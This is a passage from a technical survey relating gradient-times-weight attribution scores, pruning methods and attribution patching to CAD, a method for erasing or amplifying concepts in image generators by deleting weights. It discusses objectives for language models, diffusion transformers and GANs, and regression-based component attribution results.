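*Pruning neural networks without any data by iteratively conserving synaptic flow* (Tanaka, Yamins and colleagues, 2020) brought these methods together by defining a family of scores of the form θ·∂R/∂θ, where θ is a parameter and R is any single number computed from the output. Skeletonization fits this form up to a sign, and the scores in SNIP, Taylor pruning and Optimal Brain Damage are closely related.

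All scores in the family obey a conservation law in networks that use ReLU, which replaces negative inputs with zero, or similar functions. The scores of the weights entering a hidden neuron, including its bias, add up to the same total as the scores of the weights leaving it. Every layer in a simple fully connected network without biases therefore has the same total score, so a layer's average score is inversely proportional to its number of weights.

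Pruning all layers by a single ranking therefore removes the most weights from the largest layer and can delete it entirely, which leaves the network untrainable. To prevent this, Tanaka and colleagues recomputed the scores 100 times as they pruned, so that the remaining weights in a shrinking layer rose in the ranking. Their method, SynFlow, also replaced the loss with an R that depends only on the absolute values of the weights. This makes every score positive and requires no data, but it also prevents the scores from distinguishing one concept from another.

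CAD removes the highest scores instead of the lowest, so the same law would tend to concentrate its deletions in small layers. The cap on removals per row limits this. The law is only approximate for a UNet, which contains attention and normalisation.

### Pruning attention heads

Michel, Levy and Neubig (2019), in *Are Sixteen Heads Really Better than One?*, put a switch on each attention head of a transformer. They score a head by multiplying its output by the gradient of the loss with respect to that output, taking the absolute value, and averaging over examples. They note that this is equivalent to the 2016 version of Taylor pruning. They found the absolute value crucial, because without it large positive and negative effects on different examples cancel.

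They could remove about 20% of the heads in a translation model, and 40% in the language model BERT, without a noticeable loss. Ranking heads by this score worked better than ranking them by the measured effect of removing each one alone. When they removed heads one at a time from the translation model's encoder, only 8 of 96 removals changed translation quality significantly, and four of those improved it. Those four heads behaved like the negative components in CAD, which came five years later.

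First-order scores are still common in transformer pruning, but their gradients take a lot of computation and memory. The scores also go out of date, because removing one head changes the gradients of the remaining heads. *Greedy-Gnorm* (2026) therefore recomputes head scores after every removal, while CAD computes its scores only once.

### Narrower objectives

Hamblin, Konkle and Alvarez (2022), in *Pruning for feature preserving circuits in CNNs*, had already taken three existing pruning scores, including SNIP's, and replaced the overall loss with the activation of one chosen filter. They kept the highest-scoring kernels (small blocks of weights) and deleted the rest. For one filter in the image classifier AlexNet, 13 of the 12,864 kernels leading to it were enough to produce activations that correlated highly with the originals.

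*Interpreting and Exploiting Functional Specialization in Multi-Head Attention under Multi-task Learning* (2023) resembles CAD more closely. It computed Michel and colleagues' score separately for each task a transformer had learned, then removed the heads with the highest scores to test whether they specialised in that task.

### Gradient times input and integrated gradients

Attribution methods first applied the same approximation to a network's input. Arora, Acharya and colleagues (2026), in *Matryoshka Attribution*, write the general formula as

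score = (h − h′) · ∂J/∂h

where h is the actual value and h′ is its replacement. If h is a pixel and h′ is zero, this is gradient times input. If h is an activation and h′ is its value on another prompt, it is attribution patching, apart from a reversed sign. If h is a weight and h′ is zero, it is CAD's score.

Integrated gradients addresses the problem of flat regions, where the first-order score is zero even if removal has an effect. If J = min(1, w) and w = 4, for example, removing the weight lowers J from 1 to 0, but the score is zero. The method averages the gradient along a straight path from h′ to h:

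score = (h − h′) · ∫₀¹ ∂J/∂h dα, with the gradient taken at h′ + α(h − h′)

In the example, the gradient is 1 for the first quarter of the path and 0 for the rest. The average is ¼, so the score is 4 × ¼ = 1, which is correct.

With several variables, the path changes them all together, and their scores add up to the exact difference in J between the path's two ends. But one variable's score may not match the effect of removing only that variable. In practice, the integral becomes an average over several points, each requiring another backward pass. Arora and colleagues also prove a link to mask learning by showing that a single training step of their method gives, on average, a form of integrated gradients.

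*Greedy-Gnorm* describes a version for attention heads that scales all the attention proportions in a layer up from zero.

### Scoring internal neurons

Dai and colleagues (2022), in *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers*, applied integrated gradients to neurons in BERT's feed-forward layers. For a factual prompt, they scored each neuron by integrating the gradient of the correct answer's probability as the neuron's activation rose from zero to its actual value. They then looked for neurons that scored high across several prompts for the same fact. Suppressing these neurons should make the correct answer less likely, and amplifying them should make it more likely. CAD instead strengthens a concept by removing components with negative scores.

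Neuron conductance and internal influence also average gradients along a path, but their path changes the network's input. Conductance moves the input from a baseline to its actual value. At each step, it multiplies the change in a neuron's activation by the gradient of J with respect to that activation, then adds up the products. This measures how much of the total change in J passes through the neuron. Internal influence averages only the gradient, so it measures how sensitive J is to the neuron without considering how active the neuron is.

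Shah and colleagues adapted both methods to predict how removing components would affect three image classifiers. Both methods' predictions correlated weakly with the measured effects in all three. One likely reason is that neither method was designed to estimate what happens when a neuron's activation becomes zero.

### Attribution patching

Syed and colleagues applied attribution patching to the connections, or edges, between attention heads and feed-forward blocks in language models. They ran the model on a clean prompt and on a corrupted one, which changes some detail that matters for the task. The score of an edge is

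(e_corrupted − e_clean) · ∂J/∂e_clean

where e is the activation that the edge carries. Two forward passes and one backward pass give the scores for all edges. Syed and colleagues then took absolute values and kept the edges with the highest scores as the "circuit" for the task. This recovered known circuits well overall, although the scores were often poor estimates of the measured effects.

### Adding up the scores in a row

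Attribution patching and weight attribution are more closely related than their formulas suggest. Consider a linear layer without biases, z = Wx. At each token position t, output unit i computes

zᵢ(t) = Σⱼ Wᵢⱼ xⱼ(t)

The layer uses the same weights at every position, so the gradient for a weight is a sum over positions:

∂J/∂Wᵢⱼ = Σₜ xⱼ(t) · ∂J/∂zᵢ(t)

Multiplying by Wᵢⱼ and adding up all the weights in row i gives

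Σⱼ Wᵢⱼ · ∂J/∂Wᵢⱼ = Σₜ [Σⱼ Wᵢⱼ xⱼ(t)] · ∂J/∂zᵢ(t) = Σₜ zᵢ(t) · ∂J/∂zᵢ(t)

The last expression is the attribution patching estimate of how much J would fall if zᵢ were zero at every position. The two scores agree because zeroing all of a unit's incoming weights has the same effect as zeroing its output at every position. Molchanov and colleagues derived an equivalent identity in 2019, using a switch placed after each neuron. If the unit has a bias, the sum must also include the bias times its gradient.

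For example, suppose a unit has weights 2 and −1 and receives the inputs (1, 1) at the first token and (3, 1) at the second. Its outputs are 1 and 5. If the gradients of J with respect to those outputs are 0.5 and 0.2, attribution patching with a zero baseline gives 1 × 0.5 + 5 × 0.2 = 1.5. The gradients with respect to the two weights are 1.1 and 0.7, so the weights' scores are 2.2 and −0.7, which also sum to 1.5.

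The total score shows only that removing the whole unit should lower J by 1.5, while the separate scores show that removing just its second weight should raise J by 0.7.

CAD's scores for single weights are equivalent to attribution patching on the connections between individual neurons, with zero as the replacement value. The connection from input j carries Wᵢⱼxⱼ(t) to unit i at position t, and the weight's score is this product times ∂J/∂zᵢ(t), summed over positions.

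The choice of replacement still matters. If two prompts differ only in a name, replacing an activation with its value from the other prompt tests what depends on that name, while replacing it with zero also removes everything the two prompts have in common. Weight scores combine all positions, so opposite effects at different tokens can cancel, whereas attribution patching can score each position separately.

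### Counting a component twice

Because of the conservation law, the additive model can overestimate the effect of removing larger components. For example, a ReLU neuron without a bias has the same total score on its incoming weights as on its outgoing weights. Zeroing either set removes the neuron's effect, and zeroing both does nothing more. But the additive model adds the two totals, so it predicts that zeroing both will have twice the effect it actually has.

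Attention heads have the same problem. If the attention proportions stay fixed, a head's output depends on the product of two matrices, one that extracts information from each position and one that writes the result to the residual stream. Without biases, the scores of the weights in each matrix add up to the head's full score. The switch used by Michel and colleagues therefore counts the head's output once, while adding up the scores of all the head's weights counts it at least twice, even before including the weights that set the attention proportions.

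Many transformers use smoother functions than ReLU, such as GELU, and for these the two totals can differ. For an input of −0.5, GELU outputs −0.154. The total for the outgoing weights is then −0.154 times the gradient of J with respect to the neuron's output, while the total for the incoming weights is −0.066 times that gradient. Zeroing either set of weights is equivalent to changing the neuron's output from −0.154 to zero, so the two totals are different estimates of the same effect.

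### Comparing the methods

| Method | What is removed | What replaces it | Where the gradient is taken | Sign kept? | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skeletonization | Unit | Zero | Trained network | Yes | Shrink and understand networks |
| Optimal Brain Damage | Weight | Zero | Trained network (second derivative) | Never negative at a minimum | Shrink networks |
| Taylor pruning, 2016 | Feature map | Zero | Trained network | No | Speed up networks |
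| Taylor pruning, 2019 | Neuron or filter | Zero | Trained network | No | Speed up networks |
| SNIP | Weight | Zero | Before training | No | Train a smaller network |
| SynFlow | Weight | Zero | Before training, recomputed while pruning | Always positive | Prune without data |
| Head pruning | Attention head | Zero | Trained network | No | Shrink transformers |
| Feature-preserving circuits | Kernel | Zero | Trained network | No | Find what computes a feature |
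| Gradient times input | Part of the input | Zero | Actual input | Yes | Explain an output |
| Integrated gradients | Part of the input | Chosen baseline | Along a path from baseline to input | Yes | Explain an output |
| Neuron conductance | Nothing directly | Baseline for the whole input | Along a path of inputs | Yes | Measure the effect passing through a neuron |
| Internal influence | Nothing directly | None | Along a path of inputs | Yes | Measure sensitivity to a neuron |
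| Knowledge neurons | Feed-forward activation | Zero | Along a path from zero to the activation | Yes | Find and edit facts |
| Attribution patching | Activation or edge | Value from another prompt | Clean prompt | Not in Syed and colleagues' version | Find circuits |
| CAD | Weight | Zero | Trained network | Yes | Erase or amplify concepts |

### What is new in the diffusion work?

Nguyen and colleagues contrast CAD with pruning, which removes the least important weights. But CAD also has precedents. Its scores are signed, as in skeletonization. Its objective is for a single concept, and Hamblin and colleagues had used one for a single feature. It removes the parts with the highest scores, as the 2023 work on multi-task transformers did with heads.

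Shah and colleagues had already combined all three in image classifiers, using regression scores. To make an ImageNet classifier forget "chain-link fence", they removed eight of its 22,720 filters. Accuracy on that class fell from 66% to 20%, while overall accuracy barely changed. When the classifier labelled a picture of a ballpoint pen "keyboard", they corrected the error by removing three filters that were lowering the correct label's score. Nguyen and colleagues describe CAD as the first work to show that negative components exist, but that is true at most for diffusion models.

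CAD's contribution is combining these choices with first-order scores, which makes it practical to edit single weights in a large image generator. But it omits a useful step taken by Shah and colleagues, who compared each filter's scores on the target examples with its scores on other examples and removed the filters with the clearest difference. CAD ranks weights only by their scores for the target concept, so it can select a weight that matters just as much to other concepts.

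The success of pruning is only limited evidence for CAD's accuracy. Pruning mostly removes weights that have little effect, and it often retrains the network afterwards, which can repair mistakes. CAD removes the weights with the largest predicted effects and does not retrain. If a weight's score is too high, a pruning method merely keeps a weight it could have deleted, but CAD can delete a weight that other concepts need.

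## What has to change for language models and other generators?

The first-order score, w·∂J/∂w, can be computed for any objective J that has a gradient. The formula isn't specific to images, so applying it to a language model mostly means choosing a new J. Nguyen and colleagues based J on predicted noise, whereas a language model predicts a probability for each possible next token. A poor choice of J can make the scores useless, and they may be inaccurate even when J is well chosen.

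### The probability of an answer

Suppose a model completes "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of" with "Paris". The simplest objective is the log-probability of that answer:

J = log p(Paris | prompt)

For an answer of several tokens, J is the sum of their log-probabilities, each computed with the earlier tokens in place.

When the model is confident, this J is almost flat. Its slope with respect to the logit of "Paris" is 1 − p, or 0.02 if the model gives "Paris" a probability of 98%. If J is an average over several prompts, the prompts the model answers most confidently contribute least to its gradient. Using the probability itself as J has the same drawback, since its slope is p(1 − p).

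The logit difference compares the answer with a chosen rival:

J = logit(Paris) − logit(Rome)

Its slope is 1 for the first logit and −1 for the second, however confident the model is. The table shows the 98% case, assuming that removing a component lowers the logit of "Paris" by 3 and changes no other logit.

| Objective | Fall predicted from the slope | Actual fall |
|---|---|---|
| Probability | 0.06 | 0.27 |
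| Log-probability | 0.06 | 0.32 |
| Logit difference | 3 | 3 |

The logit difference is exact here because the example specifies the change in the logits. In practice, the scores also have to estimate that change through all the earlier layers.

Work on activation patching also favours the logit difference. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024) compares it with log-probability, probability and accuracy, and recommends it (or the equivalent difference in log-probabilities) when the measures disagree. The choice of measure can change where a fact appears to be located. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) reports that, when GPT-2 XL recalled facts, the feed-forward layers at the last token of the subject appeared much more important under probability than under logit difference. The same paper argues that probability can overlook negative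 components. In the example above, removing a component that suppresses "Paris" could raise the probability of "Paris" by at most 0.02.

With "Rome" as the rival, J measures what makes the model pick the right city, but with "the" it would also measure what makes the model name a city at all. The logit difference also leaves out every other token. If a removal lowers the logits of both "Paris" and "Rome" by 3, J stays the same, even though the model may now give a third answer.

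Some tasks have no single pair of tokens to compare. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) uses the logit difference when the correct and incorrect answers are single logits, and a difference in probabilities otherwise.

### The average margin over a text

The margin used by Shah and colleagues compares the logit of the correct token with the highest logit among all other tokens, so it takes a third answer into account. However, its gradient reflects only the incorrect token that currently has the highest logit, and a removal can change which token that is. For Phi-2, a small Microsoft language model, they used yes-or-no questions about a passage. These have only two possible answers, so the margin is the difference between their logits.

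For GPT-2, Shah and colleagues averaged the margin over every token of a story. Most words in a story have little to do with any one concept, so this average mainly measures how well the model predicts text in general. To attribute a concept, J would have to cover only the tokens that depend on that concept. Shah and colleagues report only regression scores for the two language models, so their comparison with gradient-times-parameter covers only image classifiers.

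### Predictions with and without the concept

The closest match to CAD's erasing objective compares two prompts, one with the concept (c) and one without it (c₀), on the same text. Let pₜ be the model's probabilities for the token at position t after prompt c, and qₜ its probabilities after c₀. Then

J = average over t of Σᵥ qₜ(v) · log(qₜ(v) / pₜ(v))

where v runs over the vocabulary and q stays fixed when computing the gradient. The sum is the KL divergence between the two predictions.

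The slope of each term with respect to the logit of token v is pₜ(v) − qₜ(v). If asking for a text about skydiving raises the probability of "parachute" at some position from 0.02 to 0.30, the slope for that token is 0.28. A token equally likely after both prompts has a slope of zero. The two prompts determine which tokens count, so this J needs no list of right and wrong answers.

Diffusion models have nearly the same objective. In a standard sampler, each denoising step draws from a normal distribution whose mean depends on the predicted noise. The KL divergence between two normal distributions of equal spread is proportional to the squared distance between their means. CAD's squared difference in noise predictions is therefore a KL divergence, apart from a factor that depends on the noise level.

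KL divergence can cause numerical problems in language models. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* reports infinite values for Pythia-160M, a small open model, because some probabilities were rounded to zero. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) found KL comparisons unstable when a model was almost certain of its answer.

### Why not measure the distance from the original model?

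Another possible objective, the KL divergence between the original model's predictions and the edited model's, would give every weight a score of zero because its gradient is zero in the unedited model, even though it would register any change that a removal causes. Syed and colleagues found this zero gradient in attribution patching. Comparing two different prompts avoids the problem, because the model's predictions for them already differ before any edit.

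Another way to avoid a zero gradient is to average the gradient along a path. *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (2026) studies an adapter, a small set of weights added to a model, and measures the KL divergence between the model with the adapter at full strength and with it scaled down. The gradient is zero at full strength but generally not at lower strengths. The paper's main result, a difference in similarity between attributions, was 0.31 with four steps along the path but only 0.06 with one, which is too small to distinguish from zero. This is only indirect evidence that averaging fixed the zero gradient, because one step may have been too coarse for other reasons.

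### Fixed text or the model's own text?

All these objectives can score an existing text. One forward pass gives the probability of every token, given the tokens before it, and J has an exact gradient. But the model might never write that text itself, and an edited model might express the same fact in other words.

The alternative is to let the model write an answer and have a person or another model judge whether it contains the fact. This verdict has no useful gradient, because sampling turns smooth probabilities into discrete tokens. A tiny change in one weight almost always leaves the tokens and the verdict the same, so the gradient is zero. Occasionally the change flips a token and the verdict jumps. The average verdict over many samples does vary smoothly with the weights, and reinforcement learning offers ways to estimate its gradient.

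A compromise is to sample texts once from the unedited model and then treat them as fixed. CAD-Erase does this with images. For a language model, however, the log-probability of its own samples is a poor choice of J, because its gradient averages to zero:

Σ p(y) · ∂ log p(y)/∂w = ∂/∂w Σ p(y) = 0, summed over all possible texts y

The probabilities of all possible texts always add up to 1, so making some texts more likely makes others less likely, and the changes cancel when summed. Keeping only the samples that mention the concept avoids this cancellation, as does computing the divergence between the two prompts over the whole vocabulary at each position. *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL* (2025) describes a related mistake in training, where differentiating an estimate of the KL divergence usually gives the wrong gradient.

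### A procedure for one fact

The following procedure adapts CAD-Erase to a single fact and adds the comparison with other examples that Shah and colleagues used for editing.

1. Write about twenty prompts for the fact, such as "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of", with varied wording. Keep half for testing.
2. Write reference prompts for unrelated and neighbouring facts. Some should share the relation ("The Colosseum is in the city of"), some the subject ("The Eiffel Tower is made of") and some the answer ("The Louvre is in the city of"). Keep half of these too.
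3. Choose a correct answer and a plausible rival for each prompt, and drop the prompts that the unedited model gets wrong.
4. For each remaining prompt, compute the logit difference, run a backward pass and multiply every weight by its gradient. Running totals of the scores and their squares are enough for the next step, so there is no need to store a separate score for every prompt.
5. Rank the weights by how much more they matter to the target fact than to the reference facts.
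6. Set the top k weights to zero, with a cap on removals per row, and repeat for increasing values of k. Each time, compare the actual fall in J with the sum of the removed weights' scores.
7. Test the edited model on the prompts kept back in steps 1 and 2, on ordinary text and on open-ended questions.

The varied wording in step 1 matters because transformers can hold the same information in many components and use different ones for different inputs, as *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) notes. An edit based on one sentence might affect only the components the model uses for that sentence.

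For step 5, Shah and colleagues used the statistic from a two-sample t-test:

τᵢ = (μ_T − μ_R) / √(σ_T²/n_T + σ_R²/n_R)

μ and σ² are the mean and variance of component i's scores, n is the number of examples, and T and R stand for target and reference. Suppose one weight has a mean score of 0.020 on the target prompts and 0.018 on the reference prompts, while another has means of 0.010 and 0. CAD would remove the first weight before the second. If the two weights' scores vary by similar amounts, τ ranks the second higher, and that weight matters only to the target fact. But τ can also rank a weight highly when its effect is tiny but consistent, so a minimum score may be useful as well.

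The tests in step 7 can reveal several kinds of failure:

- If the new paraphrases still produce "Paris", the edit removed one way of asking for the fact and left the fact itself.
- If the model also fails on the Louvre, the edit may have suppressed the word "Paris".
- If it fails on the Colosseum, the edit may have damaged the model's ability to name cities.
- If removing random weights of similar size from the same layers lowers J as much, the ranking has found nothing specific.

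Open-ended questions test whether the fact still appears in text the model writes itself. A judge can grade these answers, because testing does not require a gradient.

### Diffusion transformers

Many newer image generators replace the UNet with a transformer and predict a velocity instead of noise. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Models via Simulating Brain Functional Localization*, describe both kinds of model with one equation for the noisy image:

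zₜ = αₜz₀ + σₜε

In the diffusion models described earlier, αₜ and σₜ are √aₜ and √(1 − aₜ). In flow-matching models such as Stable Diffusion 3, αₜ = 1 − σₜ, and the network predicts the velocity ε − z₀, which points from the clean image towards the noise.

CAD's objective needs little change. In a flow-matching model, the noise equals zₜ + (1 − σₜ) times the velocity. Changing the prompt therefore changes the implied noise by (1 − σₜ) times the change in velocity. If J uses velocities instead of noise, it measures the same effect of the prompt but gives more weight to the noisiest steps.

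Nguyen and colleagues applied CAD to Stable Diffusion 3.5 in an appendix, but they do not explain how they adapted J. They removed at most 0.03% of the weights to erase nudity and counted exposed body parts in the images:

| Prompts | Before | After | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts known to elicit inappropriate images | 514 | 157 | 69% |
| Ring-A-Bell (adversarial) | 314 | 30 | 90% |
| MMA (adversarial) | 511 | 48 | 91% |

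On the first set, the edit worked less well than the totals suggest. Detections of female breasts fell only from 137 to 64, and detections of genitalia rose from 13 to 16. The edit also harmed ordinary images more than it had on older models. The score for how well images match their captions fell from 32.08 to 30.63, a larger drop than any of the five erasing methods caused when removing nudity from Stable Diffusion 1.4.

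Nguyen and colleagues clearly found weights that affect nudity using the scores, but they did not test objects or styles on this model. They compared predicted and actual changes in J only on version 1.4, so it is unclear whether the weaker result comes from less accurate scores or from a model that is harder to edit by deletion. This appendix appears to be the only published test of first-order weight scores on a diffusion transformer.

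Some older editing methods depend on the model's architecture. *Concurrence of Symmetry Breaking and Nonlocality Phase Transitions in Diffusion Models* (2026) describes Stable Diffusion 3 Medium as passing image and text tokens through the same attention layers. *EraseAnything++* (2026) reports that Flux, an image generator, and Open-Sora, a video generator, also lack separate cross-attention layers, so methods that edit those layers do not transfer directly. CAD can score any weight, so it does not depend on a particular kind of layer.

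Other work has located knowledge in diffusion transformers without scoring weights. In *Localizing Knowledge in Diffusion Transformers*, Zarei, Basu and colleagues (2025) measured how much the words for a concept contribute to the image through attention in each block. They then gave the highest-ranking blocks a neutral prompt, such as "a character" in place of "the Batman", and checked whether the concept disappeared. In PixArt-α, which has 28 blocks, changing the prompt in four blocks removed the recognisable style of about 80% of artists, but removing Van Gogh's style required changing it in around 12. Knowledge was more concentrated in SANA, another image generator.

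To check the ranking, Zarei and colleagues tried every set of six consecutive blocks in PixArt-α. The best set lowered a measure of style by 0.081, and the six blocks their method chose lowered it by 0.070, with about 1/28 of the computation. This supports the ranking, but the test shows where information from the prompt enters the image, which may not be where the weights store it.

Li and colleagues instead compared the activity of whole linear layers under a concept prompt and an empty prompt, the same contrast that CAD uses. They selected the layers whose activity over the generation steps did not correlate significantly between the two prompts, then fine-tuned those layers. The selection uses no gradients and does not rank the weights within a layer.

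### Autoregressive image generators

Some image generators work like language models. They represent an image as a sequence of tokens and predict each token from the prompt and the earlier tokens. All the language-model objectives therefore apply, but using a log-probability or logit difference requires treating a particular token as the right answer, even though many different tokens can produce a similar patch of image.

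Shakibania, Grebe and colleagues (2026), in *Obliviate*, tested a training objective much like the two-prompt divergence on three such models: Liquid, Emu3-Gen and Janus-Pro. They fine-tuned each model away from a concept, using the difference between its original predictions with the concept prompt and with an empty one. Their experiments suggest three lessons for choosing J:

- **Use the same earlier tokens for both prompts.** When each prompt had its own generated image, the predictions diverged for reasons unrelated to the concept, and training damaged image quality before it erased the concept.
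- **Compare whole distributions.** On Liquid, training towards single target tokens worsened FID from 14.2 to 23.2, while matching distributions with KL gave 15.4 and erased nudity about as well.
- **Choose the concept prompt carefully.** After training Liquid with "Coca-Cola logo", the brand still appeared in 5% of test images. With a long description of the logo, it appeared in 55%. For nudity, the longer description worked better.

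With these choices, the share of Liquid's images that contained nudity fell from 92% to 3% for one set of adversarial prompts. Erasing several object classes together was harder. On Janus-Pro, the average detection rate was zero after erasing one or two classes but 48% after erasing five.

Earlier attempts also relied on training. *EAR* (2025) adapted a diffusion erasing loss to Janus-Pro. *Closing the Safety Gap* (2025) found that diffusion methods transferred poorly to models that generate an image at successively finer scales, and developed a method for those models. There seems to be no published test of first-order weight scores on an autoregressive image generator. The results above support a choice of J, but fine-tuning can correct errors over many steps, whereas CAD has to select the right weights from a single gradient.

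### Diffusion language models

A common type of diffusion language model hides some tokens of a text, instead of adding noise, and learns to predict them from the rest. One could build J by hiding random tokens in a fixed text, predicting them with and without the concept in the prompt, and averaging the KL divergence between the two predictions over the hidden positions and over different numbers of hidden tokens. As in CAD, both predictions would start from the same corrupted example.

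The log-probability of a whole answer is harder to compute than in an ordinary language model, because there is no fixed order in which to add up the tokens' log-probabilities. Averaging over many patterns of hidden tokens gives a bound on it. These objectives follow from how the models work, not from experiments.

### Generative adversarial networks

A generative adversarial network (GAN) turns a random vector into an image in one pass. It is trained to produce images that a second network cannot distinguish from real ones. J can depend on the finished image, because the gradient can pass from the pixels back to the weights with no token sampling or repeated denoising in between.

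In *GAN Dissection*, Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2018) did this six years before CAD, but they removed activations instead of weights. They used a segmentation network, which labels the object at each pixel, to measure how much of an image an object covers. To find the units (channels of activations) responsible for the object, they trained a graded switch for each unit, with a penalty to keep the set of units small, instead of relying on a single gradient.

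In a GAN that generates conference rooms, turning off different sets of 20 of a layer's 512 units removed most of the people, curtains or windows. Tables and chairs became smaller but rarely disappeared. Bau and colleagues suggest that the network has learned to treat chairs as an essential part of a conference room. Windows were similarly hard to remove from bedrooms.

They also found units whose removal improved the output. Zeroing 20 units that produced visible flaws improved FID from 43.16 to 27.14 on images that strongly activated those units. Zeroing 20 random units left it at 43.17, so the improvement depended on which units they removed. The experiment did not test first-order scores, and there seems to be no published test of those scores on the weights of a GAN.

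Bau and colleagues also turned units on. Turning on the same 20 "door" units could add a door to a building, in a size and style that matched the building, but not to the sky or a tree. A unit's effect therefore depended on the rest of the image, and a single fixed score for each component cannot represent that dependence.

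## Do additive scores predict what happens when parts of a transformer are removed?

Even when J is well chosen, additive scores are useful only if their sum predicts how J changes when components are removed. Shah and colleagues tested this with COAR (component attribution via regression), which fits the scores to the measured effects of ablations instead of computing them from a gradient. The scores predicted the effects of random ablations well in GPT-2 and moderately well in a larger language model. Additive scores can therefore predict much of the effect of removing parts of a transformer, but that doesn't mean weight times gradient gives the right scores.

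### How COAR fits and tests its scores

COAR produces a separate set of scores for each input, such as one image or one story:

1. Pick a random set containing a fixed share of the components, such as 5%.
2. Set those components to zero, run the model on the input and record J.
3. Restore the model and repeat with many thousands of other random sets.
4. Use linear regression to find the scores and the constant b that minimise the additive model's squared error over all the trials.

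To test the scores, Shah and colleagues drew new random sets, predicted J for each by adding the scores of the surviving components, and computed the Pearson correlation between predicted and actual J. They averaged the correlations over many inputs. All the sets in one test have the same size, so a method can't raise its correlation by predicting that larger removals do more harm. The square of the correlation is the share of the variation in J that the scores explain after the best rescaling.

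Because the sizes are equal, adding the same amount to every score and lowering b to compensate leaves every prediction unchanged. The trials therefore show only how components compare with each other. The zero point of the scale, and so the sign of a small score, depends on which of these equivalent fits the regression produces.

| Model | Components | Removed per trial | Trials | Trials per component |
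|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 (CIFAR-10) | 2,306 filters | 10% | 50,000 | 21.7 |
| ResNet-50 (ImageNet) | 22,720 filters | 5% | 100,000 | 4.4 |
| ViT-B/16 (ImageNet) | 82,944 weight-matrix rows | 5% | 200,000 | 2.4 |
| GPT-2 | 64,512 weight vectors | 2.5% | 200,000 | 3.1 |
| Phi-2 | 55,552 blocks of ten vectors | 2.5% | 100,000 | 1.8 |

The two ResNets are convolutional networks, and ViT-B/16 is a vision transformer, which treats patches of an image as tokens. A few trials per component can be enough because each trial removes many components at once. In the vision transformer, each row was removed in about 10,000 of the 200,000 trials.

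### Image classifiers

On ResNet-18, the correlation was 0.74 when Shah and colleagues removed 10% of the filters, the same share as in the fitting trials. It fell to 0.70 at 12.5% and 0.68 at 15%. On ResNet-50, the correlation was 0.65 at 5%.

Transformers gave similar results. A vision transformer trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes, reached 0.65. A version of CLIP, which matches images with text, reached about 0.7 when 3% of its 82,944 weight vectors were missing. Vision transformers also tolerated ablation better than the ResNets, which lost much of their accuracy when 15% of their components were set to zero.

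Effects were closer to additive when the changes were smaller. Shah and colleagues repeated the ResNet-18 experiment but halved the activations of the chosen filters instead of setting them to zero. The correlation was then above 0.75 for most shares of filters between 1% and 40%. Scores from halving also predicted the effects of zeroing.

### Why measuring each component separately is not enough

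Shah and colleagues compared regression with four alternatives. The simplest, leave-one-out, removes each component on its own and measures the change in J. The others were the first-order score and the adapted versions of neuron conductance and internal influence. Regression predicted better than all four on ResNet-18, ResNet-50 and ViT-B/16, at every size of removal tested.

Leave-one-out's correlation of 0.34 on ResNet-50, the best of the four, means it explained about 12% of the variation in J, compared with 42% for regression. Leave-one-out measures the effect of each single removal exactly, so a first-order gradient method that estimated those effects perfectly would produce the same scores and the same correlation. The remaining error arises because a filter's effect changes when 1,135 other filters are also missing.

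Regression has no terms for interactions either, but its scores partly reflect them. Each score is roughly a component's average effect in networks that have already lost 5% of their other components. Suppose two filters can each compensate for the loss of the other. Leave-one-out gives both a score of zero, while regression gives them nonzero scores because both are missing in some of the trials.

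A fitted score depends on how much of the network is removed during fitting. Scores fitted with 5% of ResNet-50's filters removed were better at predicting the effects of small removals, while those fitted with 10% removed were better for large removals.

Regression's advantage did not come from using more computation. On ResNet-50, leave-one-out requires 22,720 separate removals, and regression still beat it with 20,000 trials, a fifth of the original number. On ResNet-18, cutting the trials to a fifth lowered the correlation only from about 0.70 to 0.65.

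### GPT-2 and Phi-2

Shah and colleagues used the margin as J and fitted scores for 1,000 short stories on GPT-2 and 500 yes-or-no questions on Phi-2. Unmodified Phi-2 answers 83.6% of such questions correctly.

| Share of components removed | Correlation, GPT-2 | Correlation, Phi-2 |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.83 | 0.58 |
| 2.5% | 0.85 | 0.66 |
| 1% | 0.89 | 0.66 |

The scores explained between 69% and 79% of the variation in GPT-2, more than in the ResNet-50 classifier. GPT-2's correlation was highest when 1% of components were removed, even though the scores were fitted on trials that removed 2.5%. A smaller set contains far fewer pairs of components that could interact, which seems to have outweighed the mismatch with the fitting trials.

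Phi-2's lower correlations may reflect differences between the experiments rather than a tendency for larger language models to be less additive. Phi-2 had the fewest trials per component, so its scores contain more noise. Its components also contained ten times as many vectors, and each J was measured on a single answer rather than averaged over a whole story. Averaging over tokens can smooth out abrupt changes in individual predictions. Fitting GPT-2's scores on yes-or-no questions, or doubling the trials for Phi-2, would help separate these explanations.

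These results are for vectors of hundreds or thousands of weights each. Regression on single weights is impractical for GPT-2, as it is for a UNet, because it would need more than 300 million trials at the same sampling rate. Removing scattered weights might disturb each neuron less than removing whole vectors, but weights that feed the same neuron share its nonlinear function, so their effects could still interact.

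Additivity also does not guarantee that first-order scores are accurate. Suppose

J = min(1, w₁) + min(1, w₂), with w₁ = w₂ = 4

Removing either weight lowers J by 1, and removing both lowers it by 2, so J is perfectly additive. Regression would correctly give each weight a score of 1. But both gradients are zero at the starting point, so both first-order scores are zero. First-order scores are accurate only if J is additive across weights and nearly linear as each weight shrinks to zero. The GPT-2 and Phi-2 results include no first-order scores, so they support only additivity.

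### Using the scores to choose what to remove

Random sets are also an easier test than the sets used in editing, which contain the components with the most extreme scores. Shah and colleagues show in one experiment that fitted scores can guide a targeted removal in a transformer. CLIP can misclassify a picture of a household object when a written word such as "taxi" is added to it. Shah and colleagues compared scores for images with and without such text to choose the 300 vectors, about 0.4% of the total, whose removal should most improve the classification of the altered images, and then removed them.

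Accuracy rose from 51% to 89% on new images with computer-generated text and from 54% to 86% on photographs with real written labels. It did not fall on images without the text. The additive scores were good enough to find a useful set of vectors to remove, but Shah and colleagues reported accuracy and did not compare the predicted change in the margin with the actual one. They also used separate validation images to choose how many to remove, which can compensate for errors in the size of the predictions.

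### Adding interactions to the model

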